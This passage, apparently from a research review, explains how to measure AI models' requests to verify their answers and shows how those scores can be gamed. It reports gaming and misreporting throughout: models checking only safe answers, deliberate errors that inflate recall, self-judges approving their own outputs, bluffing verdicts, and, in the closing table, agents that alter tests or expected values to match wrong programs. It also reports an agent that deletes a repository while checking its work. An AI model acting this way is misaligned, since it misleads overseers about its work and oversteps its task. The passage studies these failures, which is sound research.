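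You and colleagues ran an experiment close to this design. Their models could answer a question or consult an expert with a stated accuracy. A correct answer earned one point from either source, and consulting incurred a fixed fee and a waiting cost. If *p* is the model's chance of being right alone, the score-maximising rule is to consult when

*p* < expert's accuracy − fixed fee − waiting cost.

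If the expert is 80% accurate and the fee and waiting cost total 0.1 points, the model should consult the expert when its own chance of being correct is below 70%. Each of the seven models was tested on 2,291 questions under 54 combinations of expert accuracy, fee and waiting cost. At the highest waiting cost, 1.5 points, a correct answer from the expert scored less than a wrong answer from the model alone, so the model should never have consulted the expert.

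All seven models kept asking for verification, at rates between 20.8% and 94.1%. Six of them asked more often at the highest waiting penalty than when waiting was free, by 3.7 to 15.1 percentage points. In four, introducing a penalty of 0.1 points raised the request rate by 12.0 to 14.4 percentage points. In a broader test, 16 of 46 models almost certainly asked on more than half the questions at the highest penalty.

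Varying the price therefore can't produce a useful curve for most of these models, because the points would bunch together or move the wrong way. The experiment also differs from a test of verification requests. The models chose between answering and consulting, so they had no written candidate answer to check, and the researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning in the seven main models. Models that reason about the price before they decide may respond more sensibly. The researchers also broke down the main results by confidence instead of by whether the model would have been wrong, so the results show how the threshold moved but not the resulting recall.

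A researcher with access to a model's probabilities can get a curve without stating a price, by sweeping a threshold over the probability of the "consult" option relative to the most probable answer. You et al. recorded this relative probability. Researchers can also change the model's apparent doubt. Saxena and Upadhyay (2026), in *Nudgeability*, inserted either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer" at the end of a model's reasoning, then let it continue and either answer or call a tool. Across nine open reasoning models and two sets of questions, the doubtful sentence produced more tool calls than the confident one, by a median of 20.6 percentage points.

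A median of 42% of the changed decisions went in the right direction, meaning towards the tool on problems the model had failed without it, or away from the tool on problems it had solved. That was only 2 points more than if the decisions to change had been picked at random. On an ROC plot, adding requests at random moves a model in a straight line towards the corner where it always asks, and these models moved nearly along that line. A curve drawn from such nudges would make a model look less able to tell its errors from its correct answers than a curve drawn from its own uncertainty.

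### Sampling error

All of these figures are estimates from a limited number of trajectories. For a proportion *p* based on *n* independent cases, the approximate 95% interval is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*).

For recall, *n* is the number of wrong candidates, not the number of trajectories. With 200 wrong candidates, a recall of 45% has an interval of about 38% to 52%. With 20, the interval is about 23% to 67%. The needless-request rate is usually much more precise because there are many right candidates. In the example, it is 7.5%, give or take about 2 percentage points.

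Comparing two models takes more data than measuring one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a recall of 45% and one of 55%, a researcher needs roughly 390 wrong candidates from each model. At an error rate of 2%, that means almost 20,000 attempts per model. Signal detection measures are also imprecise when there are few errors. The example's *d′* of 1.31 has an interval of about ±0.22 with 200 errors, and about ±0.56 with 20 errors in 1,000 attempts.

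*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (Nazzal, 2026) illustrates the difficulty of scoring confidence when a model makes few errors. The model gpt-4.1-nano had to decide whether invented patients had probable Alzheimer-type impairment or impairment related to depression. Its confidence had a high area under the curve, 0.876, on 108 scored attempts, but only about seven of those were errors. The model gpt-5.5 made no errors, so its area was undefined. Nazzal also calculated an M-ratio of 0.31 for gpt-4.1-nano and sensibly treated it as exploratory.

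Recall is also undefined when the model makes no errors, and *d′* becomes infinite if recall or the needless-request rate is 0% or 100%. A common remedy is to add half a case to each of the four cells before calculating *d′*. This keeps *d′* finite but adds no information, and with very few errors the result depends heavily on the correction.

The intervals above also assume independent attempts, but repeated attempts at the same problem are not independent, because a model that asks for verification on one wrong attempt is likely to ask on the next. If 200 wrong candidates come from 25 problems with eight each, and the correlation between requests on the same problem is 0.5, they carry about as much information as 44 independent ones. The interval for recall then widens from 7 points either way to about 15. If the model's requests depend entirely on the problem, the 200 candidates count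 as only 25. Nazzal's seven errors were not independent either, because each patient description appeared in three differently worded prompts and the errors came from at most six descriptions.

The usual solution is to resample whole problems at random with replacement, keeping all the attempts at each one together. The researcher recalculates the score on each of a couple of thousand resamples, and the middle 95% of those scores is the interval. You et al. used 2,000 resamples and kept each question's decisions under all 54 conditions together. This also makes comparisons between conditions more precise, because both conditions are scored on the same questions. *AgentAbstain* made a paired comparison of the two DeepSeek generations and found that *c* rose by 0.27 (interval 0.14 to 0.41), so the shift is unlikely to be chance.

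These intervals cover only sampling error. Errors in the labels can be larger, and collecting more attempts with the same grading program narrows the intervals without correcting those errors. An earlier version of Cacioli's study used a grading program that rejected correct answers if they appeared inside a longer sentence. It missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. After Cacioli corrected the program, the information share of Mistral-7B's confidence fell from 0.328 to 0.206, and the model dropped from first to third among the four. The original value is far outside the new 95% interval of 0.189 to 0.226.

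## Scores that can be raised by checking only what is already right

Some scores can rise without a model getting better at recognising its errors, even if every label is correct and the sample is large. This is a particular risk with scores that measure how many of the answers a model chose to check are right, because the model can score highly by checking only answers that were never in doubt. Such scores can still seem sensible, since the purpose of a check is to end up with a right answer.

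### Three scores based on right answers

- **Checked accuracy** is the share of right answers among those on which the model requested a check. Researchers can calculate it from the candidates, before any repair, or from the final answers.
- **Unchecked accuracy** is the share of right answers among those on which the model did not request a check.
- **The conditional bonus** is a reward, usually given in training, for requesting a check. The model receives it only if its final answer is right.

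The table applies these scores to the running example and two other models with the same 200 errors in 1,000 trajectories. One requests checks on only 150 answers, all of which it has correctly identified as right. The other requests checks on all but ten answers, which it has correctly identified as right. In each case, checking repairs half the wrong answers it covers and breaks no right ones.

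| | Running example | Checks only safe answers | Checks nearly everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 150 | 150 | 990 |
| Checked accuracy before repair | 40% | 100% | 80% |
| Checked accuracy after repair | 70% | 100% | 90% |
| Conditional bonuses | 105 | 150 | 890 |
| Unchecked accuracy | 87.1% | 76.5% | 100% |
| Request recall | 45% | 0% | 100% |
| Needless-request rate | 7.5% | 18.8% | 98.8% |

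The model that checks only safe answers has perfect checked accuracy and a request recall of zero, so all 200 of its errors go unchecked. Checked accuracy before repair equals one minus request precision, so it falls as a model gets better at directing its requests to errors. If every request in the running example had fallen on an error, checked accuracy before repair would have been 0%.

A model can raise its checked accuracy without knowing which of its answers are right, by checking its work on easy problems, where most answers are right. Kang et al. and Long et al. found that reasoning models re-examine their work more on easier problems, so their checked accuracy may be high even if nobody has rewarded them for it.

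The model that checks only safe answers has an unchecked accuracy of 76.5%, lower than its pre-check accuracy of 80%. This can happen only if a model requests checks more often on right candidates than on wrong ones, so unchecked accuracy can be used to detect this behavior. But a model can raise its unchecked accuracy by requesting checks on nearly everything, as the last column shows. If it requests a check every time, unchecked accuracy is undefined.

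The conditional bonus also favours checking everything if checks are free. If the model can make only a limited number of checks, the best place for them depends on the size of the bonus and the chance of a repair. Let a right final answer earn 1 point, let the bonus be *w*, and let *q* be the chance that a check on a wrong candidate leads to a repair. Checking a right candidate gains *w*, while checking a wrong one gains *q*(1 + *w*) on average. Checking right candidates therefore pays better if

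*w* > *q* ÷ (1 − *q*).

The bonus would have to be worth more than a right answer when *q* is one half, as in the example, but 0.12 points is enough when *q* is 10%. The incentive to check safe answers is therefore strongest for models that are bad at repairing their errors.

In *Trust, But Verify*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) studied RISE, a method that trains a model to solve mathematics problems and judge its own solutions at the same time. They measured checked accuracy, the share of responses containing words such as "verify" or "recheck" that reached the right answer. RISE models had higher checked accuracy than models of the same size trained only to solve problems, by 3.3 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 1.7 points at 3 billion and 6.5 points at 7 billion. Their average accuracy over all responses was only 0.4 to 1.2 points higher.

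Liu and colleagues interpret this as more effective checking, which is plausible, but the RISE models could also produce the same figures by requesting more of their checks on answers that were already right. The researchers also report how often the responses contained these words, but that doesn't distinguish between the two explanations because it doesn't show which candidates were wrong.

In an example from the same work, the problem asks for the smallest positive multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2. The comparison model arrived at 222, checked that it was divisible by 2 and 3, and kept the wrong answer. The RISE model arrived at 2220 and then confirmed it with a better check, which tested for the final zero. However, only the comparison model needed to request verification, since its answer was wrong. Under checked accuracy, that request counts as a failure and the RISE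 model's request counts as a success.

### The model chooses which answers count

An ordinary test score covers every problem. Checked and unchecked accuracy each cover only the answers the model puts in that group by asking or not asking for verification, so the model can raise either score by changing which answers it asks to have checked.

The same problem arises when a model may decline to answer, because accuracy on answered questions does not account for coverage, the share of questions answered. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, compare a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right with one that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first is more accurate on the questions it answers, but the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

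Their solution is to compare models at matched coverage. A model trained to abstain usually has a fixed coverage, but a system that withholds answers below a confidence threshold can have any coverage. The researchers adjust the threshold until both answer the same share of questions, then compare their error rates. They also derive a formula that separates two reasons for a low error rate:

error rate among answered questions = *e* ÷ *k* − *A* − *D* × (1 − *k*) ÷ *k*

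Here *e* is the original error rate and *k* is the coverage. *A* is the net number of errors removed by answering better, divided by the number of questions answered. *D* is the share of abstentions on questions the original model got wrong.

The formula also works for verification requests if "answered" becomes "unchecked". *D* is then request precision, and *A* is zero if the candidates stay the same. In the running example, the error rate among unchecked answers is 0.20 ÷ 0.85 − 0.60 × 0.15 ÷ 0.85, or 12.9%. For the model that checks only safe answers, *D* is zero and the error rate is 23.5%. If two models have the same candidates and make the same number of requests, recall, precision and unchecked accuracy all rank them in the same order.

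Zhang and colleagues used the formula to study TruthRL, a training method that gives a model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Averaged over three models and three sets of factual questions, 84.3% of the trained models' abstentions fell on questions that the original models got wrong. The figure was 59.5% for a threshold on the original models' word probabilities, but 84.6% for semantic entropy, which measures how much several sampled answers differ in meaning.

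TruthRL therefore had almost no advantage over the best threshold in choosing when to abstain. Its lower error rate came from more accurate answers. The same confusion could arise in studies that train models to request verification, because a trained model may have fewer unchecked errors only because it solves more problems. A useful baseline is to have the untrained model request verification when its confidence falls below a threshold, set so that it makes as many requests as the trained model.

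Another approach is to score every question, including those the model declines to answer. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) reports coverage, the error rate among answered questions, and a utility score based on a required level of confidence. At 85%, a right answer scores 0.15 points, a wrong one loses 0.85 and an abstention scores zero, so a model that always abstains makes no errors but gets a utility score of zero.

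A separately trained component decided which of Qwen3-14B's answers to release. On TriviaQA, it released answers to 30.9% of questions, compared with 20.2% for a filter based on the model's own confidence, and the error rate among released answers was 14.5% instead of 23.0%. The lower error rate can't be the result of answering fewer questions, because the component answered more. On NQ-Open, another question set, the component also did better than the filter, but its utility was below zero, so abstaining on every question would have been better.

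A similar score for verification requests could give 1 penalty point for each check and 5 for each wrong answer that goes unchecked. The running example would get 150 + 550 = 700 points, and the model that checks only safe answers would get 150 + 1,000 = 1,150. Always asking and never asking would both get 1,000. The ranking depends on the size of the penalties. If each unchecked error added 10 points, the running example would get 1,250, which is worse than always asking. Researchers should therefore fix the penalties before they see the results.

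### Raising recall and precision with deliberate errors

Recall and precision are harder to inflate by choosing what to check, because recall counts every wrong candidate. But the model also writes the candidates, so it can raise both rates by making errors on purpose and requesting a check on each one.

Suppose the model in the running example turns 100 of its 740 unchecked right answers into wrong ones, requests checks on all 100, and then restores the right answers.

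| | Original | With 100 deliberate errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, check requested | 90 | 190 |
| Wrong, no request | 110 | 110 |
| Right, check requested | 60 | 60 |
| Right, no request | 740 | 640 |
| Request recall | 45% | 63% |
| Request precision | 60% | 76% |
| Needless-request rate | 7.5% | 8.6% |
| *d′* | 1.31 | 1.71 |
| Pre-check accuracy | 80% | 70% |
| Final accuracy | 84.5% | 84.5% |

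The model still misses the same 110 errors, but its recall, precision and *d′* are much higher. Final accuracy doesn't change because the model repairs all the deliberate errors. The fall in pre-check accuracy from 80% to 70% is the clearest warning sign.

This example is hypothetical, but a model could learn something similar without intending to deceive. Training that rewards a model for catching and correcting its own errors may teach it to write a careless first draft and then check it. Wu and colleagues excluded planted mistakes from the training target to guard against a related risk.

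### What to report alongside the scores

The first defence is to publish all four cells of the two-by-two table, along with pre-check accuracy. Researchers should compare that accuracy with the same model's accuracy before training. If the model requests checks by calling a tool, they can also run the same problems without the tool. A model that gets 70% of its candidates right with a checker and 80% without one is either making errors on purpose or relying on the checker to fix careless work.

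Researchers should also compare models at the same request rate. If a model only asks or doesn't ask, they can discard its requests at random until the rates match. On average, this leaves precision unchanged and lowers recall in proportion. For the model with deliberate errors, keeping a random 150 of its 250 requests would lower recall from 63% to 38%, below the original model's 45%. Its precision would still be 76%, so researchers would still need to compare pre-check accuracy. Random discarding is also slightly unfair to a model that could have dropped its least useful requests first.

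In everyday use, people often learn whether an answer was right only if somebody checked it. The records can then be used to calculate precision but not recall, because nobody knows how many of the unchecked answers are wrong. Auditing a random sample of the answers for which the model did not request verification makes it possible to estimate recall. The model should not be able to influence or predict which answers are sampled.

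The audit doesn't have to be large. In the running example, a random sample of 200 of the 850 unchecked answers would contain about 26 errors, giving a 95% confidence interval for recall of roughly 38% to 54%. The same audit of the model that checks only safe answers would find about 47 errors. Since none of that model's 150 requests was for a wrong answer, this would show that its recall is zero.

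### Collapses observed in training

These weaknesses matter more when a score becomes a training reward, because training strengthens whatever behaviour raises the reward. In two studies, models ended up giving nearly the same response every time. Both studies mainly concern verdicts, but a reward for requesting checks could fail similarly.

In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) trained Command R7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, to follow instructions with several requirements. An instruction might ask for exactly three bullet points and a mention of Paris. A language model turned each instruction into a checklist, and a judge model decided whether the response met each item. The more items the judge approved, the higher the reward.

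In one version, the model being trained also judged its own responses. Its accuracy on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% over 400 training steps. The model could earn more reward by writing better responses or by approving more of the responses it already wrote, and the reward was not designed to favour the first. Dash and colleagues call the shift towards approving more responses "always-yes collapse" and say the fall in accuracy is consistent with it.

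A weak judge alone doesn't seem to cause this damage. When the starting model served as a separate judge, accuracy after 200 steps was 73.8%, almost exactly the same as at the start. More likely, training caused the damage by changing the judge along with the responses.

The researchers made self-judging stable with several additions:

- They took several verdicts on each checklist item instead of one.
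- They trained the model's judging on examples with known labels.
- They added examples from its current responses if its repeated verdicts mostly agreed.
- They penalised "yes" verdicts on items from responses that had failed at least one requirement.

With all of these, accuracy reached 77.0% after 100 steps. Setting the penalty too high seemed to reduce the gain, but the difference was only 0.8 points, or about four of the benchmark's 541 prompts. Self-judging was still much less effective than using a separate, stronger judge, with which accuracy reached 84.0% after 200 steps.

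Rewarding a model for checks that find no error would create the same incentive. The model could earn the reward by getting more answers right, by checking only answers that are likely to be right, or by making its checks less strict.

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained models to label short Python functions "correct" or "buggy" and observed collapses toward each label. A model that answered "buggy" had to supply an input on which the function failed, and it earned a reward *r* only if a program confirmed the failure. A model that answered "correct" earned a reward *b* without any check, even if the function was buggy.

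On a buggy function, the model could therefore bluff and receive *b* for certain, or look for a failing input and receive *r* with probability *p*. Looking for a failing input gives a higher average reward if *pr* is greater than *b*. Before this training, one of the models, a 3-billion-parameter coder, succeeded in 73.5% of its attempts. If *r* is 1.29 times *b*, it would receive an average of 0.95*b* by looking, slightly less than by bluffing. After training at this ratio, the model called at most 3% of buggy functions buggy.

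The experiments covered seven combinations of model and task, including logic puzzles and school mathematics. No run with a ratio above 1 collapsed. Some runs slightly below 1 recovered because the models got better at producing valid evidence before bluffing became dominant. In a control, the reward for an honest verdict was random but had the same average value at the start of training. All nine control runs below the threshold collapsed, while five of the nine matching runs with a real checker did not. Rewarding only confirmed faults therefore helped.

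Rewarding the model too much for finding faults caused the opposite failure. At a ratio of 3, the coder called 93% of buggy functions buggy after 100 steps, but the share of correct functions it called correct fell from 80% to 45%. For a second code model, that share ended at 52%. At a ratio of 2, both models did about as well on correct functions as before training. In a single run on buggy functions alone, the coder stopped calling any correct function correct within 30 steps. This model would have looked excellent if judged only by recall for buggy functions, so Bottman and Oblomkov also report results on correct functions.

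One of their experiments is closer to verification requests. A small model could answer a school mathematics problem or reply "I don't know". A right answer scored 1 point, "I don't know" scored 0, and a wrong answer received a penalty. The model got 70.1% of the training problems right when it answered, so always replying "I don't know" scored higher than always answering if the penalty was above about 2.3 points.

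The two runs that collapsed had a penalty of about 9 points, judging from the published ratio, and their models answered at most 3% of test problems by the end. With that penalty, it is worth answering any problem with more than a 90% chance of success, so a model that could identify its easy problems would have kept answering them. A reward that heavily penalises unchecked errors but barely penalises requests for a check could similarly teach a model to request one every time.

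A collapsed model may still contain the relevant information. In ten collapsed models trained on logic puzzles, a probe that the researchers had fitted to internal activations before training could still tell the two kinds of puzzle apart. Given a random puzzle of each kind, it ranked them in the right order 92% to 99% of the time.

These results come from models with at most 3.8 billion parameters, and each code experiment was run only once. The code models judged functions supplied by the researchers rather than code they had written. The exact thresholds may not apply in other settings, but the reward comparison is simple enough for a developer to make before training.

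### Safeguards against gaming that researchers expected

Other studies added safeguards because their designers expected a model to game the reward. These safeguards may be sensible, but they aren't evidence that a model would have done so.

In *LocalAgent*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to decide whether images show the same physical object. The model could answer directly or send suspicious regions to a tool that compares their appearance and shape. The reward included points for a right answer and smaller amounts for suitable tool use and correct formatting.

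The researchers were concerned that the model could collect the smaller rewards, for tool use and formatting, while giving wrong answers. They therefore limited the combined reward for these to 0.06 points and the combined penalty to 0.12 when an answer was wrong. Average accuracy was 80.7% with these limits, 77.1% with looser limits of 0.10 and 0.20, and 79.5% when wrong answers received no reward or penalty for tool use and formatting.

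This supports the chosen limits, but it doesn't show that the looser ones led to gaming. The comparison gives accuracy but not the number or placement of tool calls, and it doesn't include a reward with no limits.

The cap also makes much of the tool reward depend on a right final answer, so on its own it would have the same weakness as the conditional bonus. To counteract this, Guo and colleagues labelled the items before training by testing the base model on each one with and without the tool's results. A tool call earned a reward if the model had been right only with the results, and incurred a small penalty if it had been right without them. They labelled some items "uncertain" to soften the distinction. When they removed the labels, the share of items with a tool call rose from 12.1% to 30.7%, and accuracy fell by 1.3 points.

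The trained model called the tool on 11.3% of the image pairs the base model got wrong and 6.8% of those it got right. Pairs the base model got wrong therefore received about a third of the calls, though they were 23% of all pairs. This is better than random, but the trained model made no call on 89% of the pairs the base model got wrong. These figures are not request recall and precision, because they are based on the base model's errors, not the trained model's, and the trained model called the tool before giving an answer.

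Chen and colleagues used a different safeguard when they trained models only to judge their own mathematics answers. Each training batch contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so a model that approved everything would be rewarded only half the time. They balanced the batches because a model's answers are mostly wrong early in training and mostly right later. They also discarded problems on which every attempt was wrong, so the training left out the model's most persistent errors.

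Results from RISE show why the balance matters. The 1.5-billion-parameter comparison model, which Liu and colleagues trained only to solve problems, got 55.3% of MATH500 attempts right and correctly judged 54.1% of them. On the harder AIME problems, it got 2.1% right and correctly judged 5.0%. Both judging scores are close to what it would get by approving every answer.

After RISE training, the model's accuracy at judging its own AIME attempts rose sharply to 85.0%, but rejecting every answer could have scored about 97%, because only 2.9% of the attempts were right. The MATH500 result is better evidence of a real gain. The model judged 75.9% of those attempts correctly, while giving the same verdict every time would have scored at most about 55%.

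The models that Chen and colleagues trained to judge their own answers also became better at judging another model's solutions. Their accuracy at this rose by 16.7 percentage points for the smallest model, 5.9 for the middle and 5.0 for the largest. They also solved problems with much less text than models trained to produce answers. The largest used about a quarter as much and had nearly the same average accuracy (38.4% against 38.9%). The researchers suggest that the models had learned to check when they detected a likely error and to skip needless checks.

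The test used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's solutions to 1,545 problems. GPT-4.1 rewrote them as partial solutions of varying length and inserted mistakes. Each model then continued from the faulty text. The model trained to judge its own answers reached the right answer much more often than either the base model or the model trained to produce answers.

This is good evidence that training a model to judge helps it recover from planted mistakes. The test doesn't directly show that the model places its requests for verification better, because it counted only correct final answers and didn't include versions of the partial solutions without the mistakes.

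## After the request: whether the check finds the error and the model repairs it

A model can have a request recall of 100% and still miss every error. Suppose the model in the running example checked all 1,000 of its candidates by repeating the calculation it had just made. It would request a check on all 200 wrong candidates, but if it repeated its mistake each time, it would miss all 200 errors. Its request precision would be 20%, the same as its error rate. Neither recall nor precision would change if every check worked perfectly.

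### Replaying a session to grade the candidate

Luo and colleagues measured whether the check found the error and whether the model repaired it for ten terminal agents on TerminalBench2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks with automatic graders. Each agent attempted every task three times, which gave 2,669 usable trajectories.

Three language models (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi-K3) read each trajectory without seeing the official score. They identified the action that first produced a complete solution, even if the agent later called that solution preliminary. They also recorded whether the agent then looked for outside evidence about the solution, and whether that evidence exposed an error, supported the solution or was unusable. The researchers used the majority label, or DeepSeek's labels in the roughly 4% of trajectories where there was no majority.

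The researchers then opened a fresh copy of the task, repeated the agent's recorded actions up to the candidate, and ran the official grader on the result. This produced a valid grade for 2,498 of the 2,549 candidates they replayed. When a single action both finished a solution and tested it, the replay included the test, which is harmless as long as the test leaves the solution unchanged.

The judges are the less reliable part of the method. On 20 trajectories with human-reviewed labels, their accuracy ranged from 76.67% to 86.67%, but that comparison didn't cover where they placed the candidate. All three agreed on the exact placement in 74.29% of trajectories. Unfinished work counts as a wrong candidate if they place it too early, and errors the agent has already fixed go uncounted if they place it too late.

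### Results for ten terminal agents

The averages below give each agent equal weight.

| Rate | Average | Range across agents |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates that the agent went on to check | 99.53% | 98.05–100% |
| Checks that gave a usable result | 99.36% | 98.78–100% |
| Wrong candidates on which the check exposed an error | 61.43% | 48.92–71.53% |
| Error signals that fell on wrong candidates | 92.65% | 85.48–98.69% |
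| Right candidates that passed the check | 90.25% | 86.75–93.11% |
| Passed candidates that were right | 51.52% | 29.75–67.32% |
| Exposed errors that the agent repaired | 49.36% | 23.65–75.68% |

The agents requested checks on almost everything, so their request precision was close to their error rate, which was 88% for Qwen3.5-9B and 51% for GPT-5.5. Ranking the models by request precision would therefore put Qwen3.5-9B well above GPT-5.5, even though Qwen3.5-9B ended with 26.60% of tasks correct and GPT-5.5 with 78.65%.

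The errors these checks signaled were usually real, but only about half of the candidates they passed were right. Like request precision, both figures depend on the error rate, and only 31.93% of the candidates were right before any check. If 80% had been right and the checks had worked equally well, about 90% of passed candidates would have been right, but only a little over 60% of error signals would have been correct.

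The four agents with the highest final accuracy (GPT-5.5, GLM-5.2, Opus-4.8 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash) had the four lowest exposure rates and the four highest repair rates. They are probably no worse at checking than the others, but their remaining errors may be harder to expose, as Zhou, Xu and colleagues found with judges of written solutions. Comparing the agents' checking fairly would require giving them all the same candidates.

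Luo and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.98 between an agent's repair rate and its final accuracy. This is weaker evidence for the importance of repair than it looks, because repaired tasks count towards final accuracy and a more capable agent is likely to do better on both measures.

### What the averages leave out

Near-universal checking could come from the software that runs the agents. All ten agents used the Terminus-2 framework, which gives the model a terminal and asks for an analysis, a plan and commands at each turn. According to the appendix, the framework's basic prompt doesn't tell the model to test its work, so Luo and colleagues think the habit comes mostly from the models. But their instructions to the judges mention "confirmation prompts", which suggests that the framework may ask an agent to confirm that it has finished. That question could lead to some checks.

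The measured rate of checking also depends on the unit counted. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that coding agents ran a checking command after only 6.2% to 13.6% of the turns in which they edited files, counting only commands run before the next edit or the end of the run. An agent that edits files in ten turns and then runs one test would score 10% on this measure and 100% on Luo and colleagues' measure.

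If agents already check their finished work, telling them to do so should help only a little. Zhang and colleagues added that instruction to the system prompts of seven models, and average accuracy rose by 3.3 percentage points on Terminal-Bench and 3.9 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of faults in real software projects. When they put the same instruction in the user's message instead, accuracy rose by 1.2 points on Terminal-Bench and fell by 1.1 on SWE-bench Verified.

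The judges had to record an error as "exposed" whenever a check's output clearly contradicted a requirement, even if the agent initially failed to notice. The 61.43% is therefore the share of wrong candidates for which the checks produced clear evidence of an error. Failures to repair these candidates include both agents that never noticed the evidence and agents that noticed it but couldn't fix the fault. The 61.43% can also miss exposed errors, because the labels cover only the agent's first round of checks on its first candidate, and an error that came to light in a later round counts as missed.

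Multiplying each agent's exposure rate by its repair rate suggests that agents exposed and repaired an average of 28.8% of wrong candidates, ranging from 16% (Qwen3.5-9B) to 41% (Opus-4.8). Multiplying the average rates instead gives 30.3%, a slight overestimate because agents with higher exposure rates tended to have lower repair rates.

### Training on checks of the model's own candidates

Luo and colleagues used these results to design a training method called Student-Conditioned Verification Distillation. In ordinary distillation, a small model (the student) imitates complete solutions by a stronger one (the teacher), so it learns to check the teacher's candidates, whose errors may differ from those in its own. In the new method, the student works until it has a complete candidate, and then the teacher takes over with the same files and history.

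The researchers gave the teacher, GLM-5.2, a temporary instruction to test the candidate against the task's requirements, repair any fault and test again. They kept only the trajectories that passed the official grader and deleted the instruction. They then trained each student on the teacher's part alone, using about 7,500 examples.

| Student | Before training | Trained on the teacher's complete solutions | Trained on checks of its own candidates |
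|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.59% | 27.72% | 36.33% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 46.44% | 55.06% | 63.30% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 38.20% | 45.32% | 49.81% |

These are final accuracies on TerminalBench2.1. On SWE-bench Verified, which differs from the training tasks, ordinary distillation lowered accuracy by 6.40 to 25.87 points. The new method's effects ranged from a 2.20-point drop to a 4.27-point gain.

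Final accuracy alone would overstate how much checking helped. It equals the share of candidates that were right at first, plus the share that went from wrong to right, minus the share that went from right to wrong. Averaged over the three students, the accuracy of first candidates rose by 5.50 points and the net gain from later changes rose by 7.24, so almost half of the improvement came before any check. The published breakdown doesn't separate finding errors from repairing them, so it is unclear which of the two improved.

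Another experiment with Qwen3.5-9B varied only whether the student or the teacher wrote the candidates. Accuracy was 33.33% with the student's candidates and 29.21% with the teacher's. Each version had three test runs, with standard deviations of 1.40 and 2.42 points, so the difference is suggestive at best, but it fits the earlier evidence that models learn little about their own errors from those of others.

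### Catching wrong answers without breaking right ones

A stricter check catches more wrong answers but also rejects more right ones. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* measures this trade-off in eight open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters, on questions in mathematics, science and common sense. Each model wrote its reasoning one step at a time and then judged the answer. If it judged the answer wrong, it named the first faulty step and resumed its reasoning from the step before. This repeated until the model accepted an answer, could not find a faulty step or ran out of rounds.

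The researchers compared a single judgement with three ways of combining nine judgements:

| The model revises the answer if | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers left alone | Right first answers broken | Wrong first answers fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single judgement is "wrong" | 68.3% | 66.9% | 10.9% | 6.2% |
| Any of nine is "wrong" | 94.6% | 30.9% | 21.4% | 8.1% |
| Most of nine are "wrong" | 70.2% | 69.9% | 12.7% | 6.3% |
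| All nine are "wrong" | 34.7% | 94.6% | 6.0% | 3.5% |

The last two columns have different denominators: "broken" is a share of the answers that were right at first, and "fixed" is a share of those that were wrong. Whether self-correction helps therefore depends on accuracy before the check. At the rates for a single judgement, self-correction fixes as many answers as it breaks when about 36% of first answers are right. The models averaged about 52%, so for every 100 questions they would have broken 5.7 right answers and fixed 3.0 wrong ones. With nine judgements, they would still have broken more answers than they fixed under all three rules.

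Self-correction severely reduced accuracy in some cases. With ordinary, unstructured reasoning, gpt-oss-20b answered 21% of AIME competition problems correctly. Writing one step at a time raised the accuracy of its first answers to 61%, but self-correction then lowered it to 30%. A researcher who compared only the 30% with the 21% would see an improvement and could easily miss the drop.

When the researchers told the model which of its answers were wrong, the same procedure reached 72%. The model could evidently repair many of its errors, but was limited by its own verdicts on which answers were wrong. Results with perfect verdicts overstate a model's ability on multiple-choice questions, though, because it can keep trying until it hits the right option. That may be why Llama-3.2-3B rose from 22% to 63% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

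How the loop ended was a good indicator of whether it had done harm. When it ended with the model accepting an answer, the model had changed 2.5% of right first answers to wrong ones and corrected 6.4% of wrong ones. When it ended with the model calling an answer wrong but not finding a faulty step, the figures were 51.3% and 2.0%. When it ran out of rounds, they were 77.4% and 5.4%.

The researchers therefore added a rule that restores the first answer in the two harmful cases, and gpt-oss-20b's accuracy on AIME rose to 63%. They seem to have chosen this rule after seeing results on the same problems, so it may help less on new ones. It also can't restore the first answer when the model confidently accepts a worse one. Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on commonsense questions still fell from 59% to 56%.

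When an agent checks its work, the check can cause it to fail the task. In one case that Zhang and colleagues describe, Qwen3.7-Max had to set up a code repository that deploys websites automatically. Without an instruction to verify, it tested the sites and passed. When instructed to verify, it deleted the repository to prepare for another test, which also removed the deployment script. It rebuilt the repository but failed the task.

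### How agents' own tests fail

Finding out why checks miss errors requires reading them. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, examined 249 programs that agents had tested and submitted but which failed an independent evaluation. The programs came from six models working on 17 tasks in finite element analysis, which predicts how a structure bends or vibrates by dividing it into small pieces. Such a program can run without errors and still produce plausible but wrong numbers.

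Three language models sorted the failures into categories, and a failure could fall into more than one. A fourth model decided the 145 cases in which the three disagreed on any label.

| Weakness in the agent's checking | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tests left out relevant shapes, loads or outputs | 182 (73.1%) | GPT-5.6 Sol tested only a perfect cube, and its program failed on a distorted shape |
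| The tests checked only general properties | 175 (70.3%) | GLM-5.2 took the symmetry of a matrix, among other properties, as confirmation that its method was right |
| The tests shared an error or unproven assumption with the program | 71 (28.5%) | Kimi K3 misread a material parameter in both the program and the expected results |
| The agent changed the test, or its reading of the result, to fit the program | 30 (12.0%) | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected value with one that matched its wrong output |
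| The agent changed the program after its last test | 15 (6.0%) | GPT-5.6 Luna introduced an error after its tests had passed |
| The tests allowed too much error | 11 (4.4%) | GPT-5.6 Luna's tolerance was so wide that an answer of zero would have passed |

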